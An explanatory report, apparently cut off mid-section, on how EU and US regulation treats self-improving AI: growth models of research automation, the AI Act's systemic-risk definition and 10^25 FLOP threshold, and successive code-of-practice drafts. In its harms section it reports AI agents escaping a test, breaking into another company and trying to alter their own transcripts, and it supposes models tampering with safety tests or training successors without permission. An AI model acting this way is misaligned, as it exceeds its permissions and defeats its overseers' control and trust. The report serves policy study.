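# How governments have treated self-improving AI in draft regulation

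## What is self-improving AI, and why is it hard to regulate?

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that helps make more capable AI. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. This was speculation for decades, but by 2026 the leading AI companies were using their own models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next models. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States had also begun to write rules relevant to this practice.

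AI research automation is the use of AI to develop AI, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. It can be partial, with people doing the rest, or full, with AI systems running the whole process. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. A company can automate much of its research without this loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, says that some observers see such use as the early stages of Good's intelligence explosion, while others see it as closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

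### Four things that go under one name

"Self-improvement" can refer to at least four different activities, and official texts often run them together.

A model modifies itself when it changes its own code, the environment it runs in or its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). A model copies itself when it transfers its weights to another machine and runs there; the copy is no more capable than the original. A model trains other models when it writes their training data, grades their answers or runs the training job. Developers already rely on this at massive scale, for instance by having one model filter the text that another will learn from. When a company uses AI to do its research, the thing that improves AI is an organisation with staff, a budget and many chips.

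A model release from February 2026 shows how easily the labels are confused. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had helped to create itself. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes the company's account that researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, and used early versions to improve the training of later ones. This is AI research automation, though an unusually circular kind, because engineers used one version of a tool to prepare the next. The account does not describe a model rewriting its own weights.

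*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts two of the four activities into a single phrase, listing risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) groups the activities differently in two places. Its list of worrying capabilities has one entry for models that self-replicate, self-improve or modify their own environment, and a separate entry for automating AI research. Its description of loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, puts self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of other AI systems in one sentence.

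Researchers have made finer distinctions. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In recursive software research, AI agents improve the algorithms that make them good at improving algorithms. In recursive learning, the procedure stays fixed while a model repeatedly trains on data it generated itself and gets better at generating data. The paper treats a model that escapes onto the internet as a separate problem. Testers can also separate the categories. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives separate results for AI research tasks and self-replication tasks.

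Good computer security is a sensible response to a model that copies itself without permission, but it does very little about a company that automates its research, since the company authorised the work. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues observe that nobody has settled what would count as meaningful approval. If a manager's decision to assign the work counts, most AI research automation already complies.

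### How the loop works

Suppose a company uses AI to do all of its research and has a fixed number of chips. The AI researchers take 12 months to double the efficiency of their own software, so the same chips can then run twice as many of them. The next doubling may take less time, depending on how much harder it is than the last one.

If each doubling of research effort yields two doublings of efficiency, the next doubling of efficiency takes only about 1.4 times as much work, and a workforce twice the size finishes it in 8.5 months. If each doubling of effort yields one doubling of efficiency, the next takes twice as much work, so the larger workforce again needs 12 months. If it yields only half a doubling, the next takes four times as much work and 24 months. The table continues this example, with the simplifying assumption that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work.

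| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | about 31 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| ½ | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 180 months |

The left-hand column shows what economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*. Chan and colleagues derive it from a standard growth equation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ, where A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. *r* is defined as λ/β. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate increases only if λ is larger than β, which means *r* is above 1.

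Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* for AI from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They average the underlying figures and calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after roughly a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

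That result is less certain than it looks. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for *r* extends well below 1, where progress slows. The data also come from years in which companies were adding chips very quickly, so the estimates may attribute to software some gains that the hardware made possible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also note that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which biases the estimates downward.

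The size of the initial speed-up from automation matters as well as the value of *r*. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models that speed-up separately from the returns that follow. A company could therefore get a large one-off jump in pace even if progress slowed afterwards, and that might be enough to concern a regulator.

Diminishing returns, the β in the equation, are one of the two most discussed brakes on the loop. Each idea can be found only once, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicate text from training data scraped from the web. The paper also sets a stricter condition for an explosion than *r* above 1. Acceleration can be sustained only if returns are high enough in both efficiency and capability.

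The other constraint is compute, the processing power that experiments use. Adding automated researchers does not add chips. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. It still could if small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough, and they call the evidence mixed.

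This arithmetic assumes full automation. If humans still do some of the work, their tasks limit how fast it goes. For example, if AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, the whole process would run only five times faster. Toner and colleagues describe this as one of several patterns that experts expect. In another, people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so progress may be very fast while humans remain central to it. The workshop participants did not agree on which pattern is more likely, and each camp's assumptions let it explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other.

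### From faster research to harm

Chan and colleagues describe three ways the acceleration could do damage. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe the same three in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress.

The most familiar argument is that dangerous capabilities arrive before the defences against them. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person. The argument is weaker for computer security, where defenders can use a new model to find and patch flaws before attackers have access to it.

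Human oversight could also weaken. As AI takes over research, people review less of it, understand less of what they review, and may lose the expertise to notice a fault. A model with unwanted goals could then tamper with safety tests or with the training of its successor. Automation alone is enough for this to happen, even if *r* turns out to be low, whereas the other two routes depend on progress speeding up. The evidence so far is suggestive. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about 1,200 of its internal agents had coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broken into the AI company Hugging Face and attempted to alter their own transcripts. Each agent was supposed to complete a cybersecurity test in isolation. The incident was a serious failure of containment, but an AI system corrupting its successor remains hypothetical.

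The remaining route is concentration of power. If a company's internal models are far better than anything the public can use, the company gains an advantage in business, and possibly in hacking and persuasion, that nobody outside can match. Chan and colleagues extend the worry to states and branches of government. Fist and colleagues concede that it is speculative. They support it more with the history of companies, including the Dutch East India Company's violent seizure of the nutmeg trade, than with observations of AI.

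Experts at Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed about whether a system that is excellent at AI research would be excellent at anything else. Some thought it obviously would be. Others expected such a system to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could do much in biology or manufacturing. If the second group is right, there would be a lag between automation inside AI companies and large effects outside them, which governments could use to respond.

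### Why product rules fit badly

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. It may last a few months or the model's whole life. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The leading companies automate research largely through internal deployment, often with models they have not yet released.

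Product regulation usually begins at the point of sale. A manufacturer designs and tests a toaster before shipping it, and the law focuses on shipping because the toaster can harm few people outside the factory before then. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI rules have inherited the assumptions that development comes before use, that the risk comes from outside users, and that duties start at market entry.

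A model that does research fits poorly into separate stages of development, launch and public use. It is in use while it develops something else, and its own developers may be retraining it at the same time. Its users are employees, who sometimes work with a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Recursive self-improvement also has no obvious launch date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a gradual build-up of compounding improvements, with no agreed signal for when to monitor more closely or pause.

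The EU AI Act partly follows the product-law pattern. Recital 114 calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" (quoted from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* page). The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market release (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* page). Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act applies to internal deployment.

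Besides the problem of timing, regulators get almost no outside information about models that are deployed only internally. Once a model is public, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, so a regulator learns things that the developer did not volunteer. Kwon and Casper contrast internal deployment with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies file trial protocols before and during testing. A drug is also a product, but its regulator gets involved years before the first sale. Lawmakers could give AI regulators the same early access, but mostly they have not done so.

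### Who writes the rules, and which of them bind

The EU AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. The US government set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023 to test AI and issue guidance, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

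The texts that deal with self-improving AI have very different legal weight. A law in force binds the companies it covers, though regulators cannot always enforce it immediately. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them started only a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recital within a law, such as the one on self-replication, helps courts and officials interpret the articles but creates no obligation by itself.

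A voluntary code does not bind developers who decline to sign it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) presents the EU code as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act with less paperwork than other methods require. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance by other means. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show separately that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

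A draft can still change, and a passage removed before the final version has no legal force, even if people still quote it. A bill is a proposal before a legislature. Despite its title, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in September 2025, is a bill and would impose duties on developers only if it became law.

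## When does the EU AI Act treat a model as a systemic risk?

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would ban a few uses, regulate risky ones such as screening job applicants, and leave most others nearly alone. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, so it had no obvious place in this scheme. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the chapter on general-purpose models came from the Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments.

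After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the argument in 2023 was about how strict the Act's new chapter on general-purpose models should be. Late in the talks, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and preferred codes of conduct. The December 2023 deal created two tiers of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to respect copyright law and, with some exceptions for open-source models, document its model. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have further duties under Article 55, chiefly to assess and reduce those risks.

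The Act has no article on AI research automation. A developer therefore has to consider the dangers of such automation only if its model belongs to the upper tier and those dangers count as a systemic risk.

### The definition of systemic risk

Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines systemic risk as a risk that meets three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

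Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this relative standard refers to no fixed level and that the Commission expects it to rise. The Commission's earlier explainer, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), adds that the list of models may also change as society adapts to more advanced AI. If AI speeds up AI research, the standard rises faster. A model that can do useful research on its own could fall below the standard once competing models are far enough ahead, even though it could still do the same research.

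AI research automation mostly satisfies the capability condition, because only models near the frontier can run long experiments with little help. The danger seems to come from the model, because the company already had the staff and many chips but lacked a model that could do the research. A developer might object that the danger belongs to the company, since the same model would be harmless in a small university lab, but this objection seems weak for the same reason.

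The market condition is harder to apply. On a narrow reading, it requires an economic effect in the EU, such as distorted competition or disrupted trade. On a broad reading, a serious and foreseeable threat to public safety in Europe counts as an impact on the market, because the definition lists such harms among the causes of that impact. Recital 110 supports the broad reading, since its examples include major accidents and chain reactions that could affect an entire city, and it doesn't require them to have an economic effect. The wording is probably odd because the Act rests mainly on the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for its single market, which gave the drafters a reason to tie even catastrophic risks to trade.

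A model's reach does little to bring AI research automation within the definition. A model that only a company's employees use has hardly any reach, and a popular model has reach because of its customers, whatever it also does in the lab. Anyone arguing that research automation is a systemic risk therefore has to rely on harm, and faster research is not a harm in itself. If AI halves the time a company needs to build its next model, and that model is safe, the definition does not apply. The argument also has to include a way for faster research to lead to harm, such as dangerous capabilities that arrive before the defences, weaker human oversight, or a concentration of power.

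Of the three risks, weaker oversight has the most official support as a systemic risk, since the European Commission counts loss of control over a model as one. It also does not depend on an intelligence explosion. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026, further failures of this kind would be hard to call unforeseeable. Concentration of power is the most speculative of the three, but it best fits the narrow, economic reading of systemic risk, since one company could come to dominate European markets.

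The value chain runs from the developer, through the companies that build products on its model, to their customers. A research model that never leaves the lab can still affect those customers. If it corrupts the training of the next model, or overlooks a fault, and the company sells that next model, every product built on it may inherit the problem. The definition requires only that the risk *can* spread in this way.

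On the broad reading, AI research automation fits the definition, but more as a cause of systemic risks than as a systemic risk itself. Pistillo notes that the drafters of the EU code of practice also placed it among the sources of systemic risk.

### What recital 110 adds

The Act comes closest to mentioning self-improvement in recital 110. The recital, as published by the European Commission, lists dangers identified in international approaches, including models copying themselves or "training other models".

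Taken literally, the phrase "training other models" in Recital 110 covers a great deal of ordinary work, and it sets no minimum level of capability or autonomy. It does not cover an AI system that designs experiments and writes research code while engineers start the training runs, which is closer to what worries most people about AI research automation. Other parts of the recital partly fill this gap by listing unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and by naming a model's autonomy and access to tools as influences on systemic risk.

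A recital imposes no duty, so a developer does not break the law by letting one model train another. But if a developer in the upper tier left self-replication and the training of other models out of its risk assessment, the AI Office could cite recital 110 as evidence that lawmakers had these dangers in mind when they defined systemic risk. The Office would still have to show that the three conditions in Article 3(65) were met. Only the Court of Justice of the EU could authoritatively settle a dispute over interpretation.

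### Two routes into the upper tier

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to enter the systemic-risk tier. Either it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Both routes classify the model regardless of what the developer does with it, so two companies with similar models are in the same position even if one automates all its research and the other automates none.

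The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, one ground for treating it as a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the total is the model's training compute. The developer can contest the presumption but must provide the evidence.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. Because companies reserve their chips long before a large training run, the Commission tells them in its guidelines to estimate the total training compute before the run starts. The AI Office may therefore hear of a model months before anyone can test it. The developer must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate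 it. It doesn't have to report how much of the development work AI did.

A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. According to the guidelines, the developer cannot base this argument on safeguards, because a model with safeguards still has risks that someone must keep assessing. So a developer presumably could not leave the systemic-risk tier by promising to keep its model from being used for AI research. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still place the model in the tier and fine the developer.

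Designation is the route for models that the compute threshold misses. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which fall roughly into three groups:

- The size of the model and its training: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the quality or size of the training data, and the compute.
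- What the model can do: the kinds of input and output it handles, its results on benchmarks, its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy, how well it scales, and the tools it can use.
- Its reach: the number of business customers and other registered users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

None of these criteria directly covers whether a model can speed up AI research. The closest are the model's autonomy and its access to tools, which the European Commission has said in its guidance on AI agents can be decisive for designation. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

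### Working out the 10^25 threshold

For many large language models, the Commission's guidelines accept a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six in the formula is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. It gives too high a figure for models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

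Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Austria's regulator RTR reached the same figure for Meta's Llama 3 405B, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade publication Digital Magazin. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens needs 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold.

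A smaller model can still exceed the compute threshold, because the guidelines also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training data that another model generated and that the public cannot access. This includes discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100.

Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model wrote one trillion of the smaller model's 20 trillion training tokens, and the developer kept one in ten of the tokens it generated. The larger model would then have generated ten trillion tokens, using about two operations per parameter for each.

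| Model | Its own training | Private synthetic data | Total | Threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | none | 3.8 × 10^25 | above |
| 30 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10^24 | none | 3.6 × 10^24 | below |
| 30 billion parameters, data partly from the larger model | 3.6 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^24 | about 1.2 × 10^25 | above |

The last model is close enough to the threshold that the estimation method matters, since the guidelines allow an error of 30%. If the developer published the synthetic data, it would not have to count the compute used to generate it. It never has to count the compute used to train the larger model.

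Later training also counts toward the threshold. The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts, including work done after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer of the 30-billion-parameter model began with no synthetic data and then spent another 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP on improving it, the total would reach the threshold. Companies whose models start below the threshold are supposed to keep a running total of the compute they use.

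A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the 405-billion-parameter model. If the original model was in the upper tier, the modified one is too. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach this level.

Generally, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities counts, but developers may leave out compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory experiments that lead to a better training method. This exclusion could matter a lot for automated AI research. If AI agents run thousands of experiments and build the results into the next training run themselves, no human has learnt the lessons, so on a literal reading the experiments count. A more automated company could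 then report more compute than a less automated one for an identical model.

The company would answer that its engineers read the agents' reports and approved the changes. If the agents also acted on the results directly, the word "only" makes this harder to argue. None of the guidelines' examples involves AI agents working as researchers, and the drafters may not have considered that case. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission has said it will base enforcement on them.

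### The threshold in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at 10^25, according to the official text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. LexisNexis's *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarizes an internal Commission document from February 2026 that lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The journalist Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the same document gave lower priority to the criteria for designating a model. Two months later, in *AI model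 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, that it had not committed to doing so, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

One complaint about the 10^25 FLOP threshold is that it catches too many models. In 2024 the Commission could still say that a handful of companies developed models above it. As chips become cheaper, companies well behind the frontier can afford that much compute, and their models fall into a category that lawmakers meant for the most advanced ones.

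### Does compute still measure capability?

A more serious complaint for self-improving AI is that the threshold might miss dangerous models, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives the example of an efficient model below the threshold that has more dangerous capabilities than a wasteful one just above it. The Commission partly agrees. In its guidelines, it calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends it as the most suitable measure for now because companies can estimate it fairly easily. Compute can also be estimated before training, when there is no model to benchmark.

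Automating AI research could widen the gap quickly, because finding more efficient algorithms would be one of the main goals of automated researchers. Each time training efficiency doubles, the compute needed for a given capability halves. After seven doublings, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 8 × 10^22, which is below even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. The scenario by Chan and colleagues starts with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. At that pace, without any acceleration, seven doublings would take a little over two and a half years.

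The Act's systemic-risk tier is aimed at the most advanced models of the day, so a model would no longer belong in it once the frontier had moved past its capabilities. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid does not become harmless when a better one appears. Unless defences have improved in the meantime, a standard based on how a model compares with the frontier handles such a model badly, whatever the compute threshold is.

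No change to the threshold can address both complaints, because it would have to be raised to exclude models that are merely large and lowered to include more of the efficient ones.

The Commission can legally designate models below the compute threshold, but in practice this is a weaker safeguard than the threshold itself. A developer whose model is above the threshold has to notify the Commission and carries the burden of proof, whereas the Commission has to discover a smaller model, gather evidence and justify a decision. Until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, its guidelines recognise only two triggers for the duty to notify, and both are amounts of compute. A developer with an unusually efficient model can therefore wait for the Commission to find it, even though a small model that matches the frontier has high-impact capabilities and so meets Article 51 without any presumption.

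This is a particular problem for models that do AI research before their release. There is also disagreement about whether the Act covers these models at all before release.

### ESM3 and the limits of "general-purpose"

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. A model too specialised to count as one, as a biology model might be, stays outside the systemic-risk tier however dangerous it is.

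ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A scientist gives it part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or a description of its function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU should regulate ESM3 in the upper tier but currently does not. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and untested. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

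The Act does not define "generality", so it is unclear whether ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model. Recital 98 supports including it, because the recital treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII also gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant type of input or output. The Commission's guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is excluded. Their test for a general-purpose model is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. They give models of weather or physical systems as examples that do not qualify.

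Qureshi and colleagues treat language as the main obstacle and state that even the smallest ESM3 passes the compute test, with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure is probably wrong for the small version, because the approximation gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through the data, using 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report. The larger number probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which the company offers only through a filtered online service. If so, the model they worry about most, the small one that anyone can download, may fail both parts of the test.

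Under the guidelines, a model that fails this test may still, in exceptional cases, count as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Whether ESM3 qualifies depends on whether designing proteins, predicting their shapes and labelling their functions are distinct tasks or one specialism. Qureshi and colleagues would like the Commission to treat them as distinct, designate ESM3 and revise the guidelines, which it can do alone. They also consider using other laws, such as export controls, and amending the Act so that designation no longer depends on being general-purpose, which would be more robust but slow.

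The guidelines could leave a similar gap for AI that improves AI. They count code as text, so the coding models behind most AI research automation pass the language test. But a specialised system that designs chips or searches for better network architectures might not produce language. The Commission's examples suggest that the Commission would treat it as narrow, however much it sped up its owner's research.

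## How did the drafts of the EU code of practice describe AI that does AI research?

The AI Act calls for a code of practice that identifies the systemic risks developers should look for. Thirteen outside experts wrote it between October 2024 and July 2025, with three public drafts before the final version. At first they listed the automation of AI research as a systemic risk in its own right, but the final version lists it as one of 14 capabilities that might contribute to some other risk. Only the final version counts for compliance, but the drafts show which descriptions of the danger the experts tried and dropped.

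### Who wrote the code

The AI Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs, who worked in four groups. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) say the office chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests at stake. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, which handled the list of risks, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

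Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part in the drafting process. The chairs received 354 written responses to their first draft and 336 to their second. They also held separate workshops for AI companies, and the European Commission promised to share the minutes with everyone registered in the process. Laura Caroli wrote in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase* (2025) that roughly a fifth of the participating experts came from industry. She divided the civil society groups into those worried about existential risk, those concerned with privacy and other fundamental rights in the nearer term, and copyright holders' organisations. The argument over the list of risks was mostly between the first two, though some companies sided with the second.

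The chairs had very little time and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by about ten weeks. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, called the schedule "insane" in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and blamed the European Parliament for starting the process late.

### Four versions of the same risk

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) listed six systemic risks in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The fourth was "Automated use of models for AI Research and Development". They explained that this "could greatly increase the pace of AI development" and might lead to unpredictable new models with systemic risk. They listed loss of control separately, in a single line about being unable to control powerful autonomous models.

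The entry on AI research covered people's use of a model, even if the model did not act on its own and nobody lost control of it. A company that used AI to double the speed of its research would have had to treat this as a systemic risk, even if engineers approved every step. The chairs listed self-improvement further down, as a dangerous capability rather than one of the six risks, together with self-replication and the ability to train other models. They also named feedback loops as one way a risk can unfold, but left the phrase out of the equivalent list in later versions.

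A month later, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the main list to five entries by moving research automation into one called "Loss of human oversight", which covered the inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous AI. One of its examples was a model whose research capabilities "could greatly accelerate AI research and development", which repeated the earlier concern about speed almost word for word.

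The chairs also added automated AI research to the capabilities that signatories should consider as sources of risk. They widened the item on self-improvement to include a model's ability to "train and develop itself or other models" and mentioned self-modification in another item. They warned readers not to treat unchanged passages as settled, because the chairs might not have got to those passages yet.

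The third draft, from March 2025, restored the heading "Loss of control" because commenters had found it clearer. The entry named self-improvement, which none of the main risks had mentioned before. It also covered models capable of "conducting autonomous AI research and development" that could lead to new models with systemic risk emerging unpredictably and without adequate safeguards. The draft replaced "automated" with "autonomous" and dropped the reference to speed. This concern is narrower than the original but arguably clearer, because it gives some idea of what would go wrong.

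Elsewhere in the third draft, the chairs did address how a company uses its models. If signatories used a model solely to develop another one that they planned to release in the EU, they would only have to "consider notifying" the AI Office. This might not have applied to a model that was also used for other work, although the same sentence covered significant internal use of models that the company never meant to release in the EU.

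The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the things from which loss of control may emerge. The description no longer mentions the unpredictable arrival of new models, and an earlier draft had already dropped the mention of speed. Self-improvement and research automation remain separate items in the list of risk sources.

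| Text | Place of research automation among the main risks | What the entry gives as the danger | Related items among the risk sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | An entry of its own | Much faster AI development, with unpredictable new models | Self-replication, self-improvement and training other models |
| Second draft, December 2024 | An example under "Loss of human oversight" | The same, as part of failing to oversee and control AI | The same, plus self-modification and automated AI research |
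| Third draft, March 2025 | Part of "Loss of control" | New models emerging unpredictably without adequate safeguards | Self-improvement and automated AI research, as separate items |
| Final code, July 2025 | A possible cause of "Loss of control" | Humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Self-improvement and automated AI research, as separate items |

The second draft no longer listed research automation separately, but it still described acceleration within a risk that signatories had to cover. The chairs made a larger substantive change in the third draft, dropping the idea that speed itself could be dangerous.

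### What the change means for a signatory

The final code requires signatories to always assess four specified systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories decide whether to assess other risks through a process that leaves a lot to their own judgement.

A signatory first lists the risks that its model could pose, based on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then analyses the characteristics of each risk, including its source, and decides which risks are systemic. The signatory should consider research automation as a possible source during this analysis, but the presence of a source does not by itself make it a systemic risk.

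Suppose that at one company AI agents do most of the research, engineers approve every experiment, and progress is twice as fast as before. At a second company, an agent starts training a successor without permission. The first draft would have required both companies to treat their use of AI as a systemic risk. Under the final code, the second company clearly has a loss-of-control problem. The first company must also assess loss of control, but it could reasonably conclude that its engineers are still in charge, and none of the other three specified risks covers the faster progress.

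The code does cover some of the harms that might follow from faster research. If the first company's next model can help someone design a virus, the company has to assess that model for biological risk. The code also includes concentration of power among the examples that signatories must draw on when they list possible risks. The characteristics that signatories are asked to weigh include whether a risk could materialise too quickly for mitigations to keep up.

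Nobody is required to judge the overall pace of development or whether it leaves outsiders enough time to prepare. Assessments concern particular models, so a company could find each of its models acceptable while the time between them shrank from a year to a month. Signatories do have to estimate when they will reach the next level of certain risks, and the AI Office might notice the acceleration from those estimates.

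The final wording allows a conscientious developer to treat the speed of research as a cause of lost control, since engineers who receive more research than they can read will gradually stop checking it properly. Under the code, signatories should resolve doubts about the risk list in good faith, considering probability and severity. A less conscientious developer could still discount speed by pointing out, correctly, that its staff can shut the model down.

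The list matters mainly to the few companies for which the safety chapter is relevant. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that there are between 5 and 15 of them worldwide. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list might belong in official guidelines instead, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every developer, including those outside the code, but the list stayed in the code.

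### Testing research automation against the chairs' criteria

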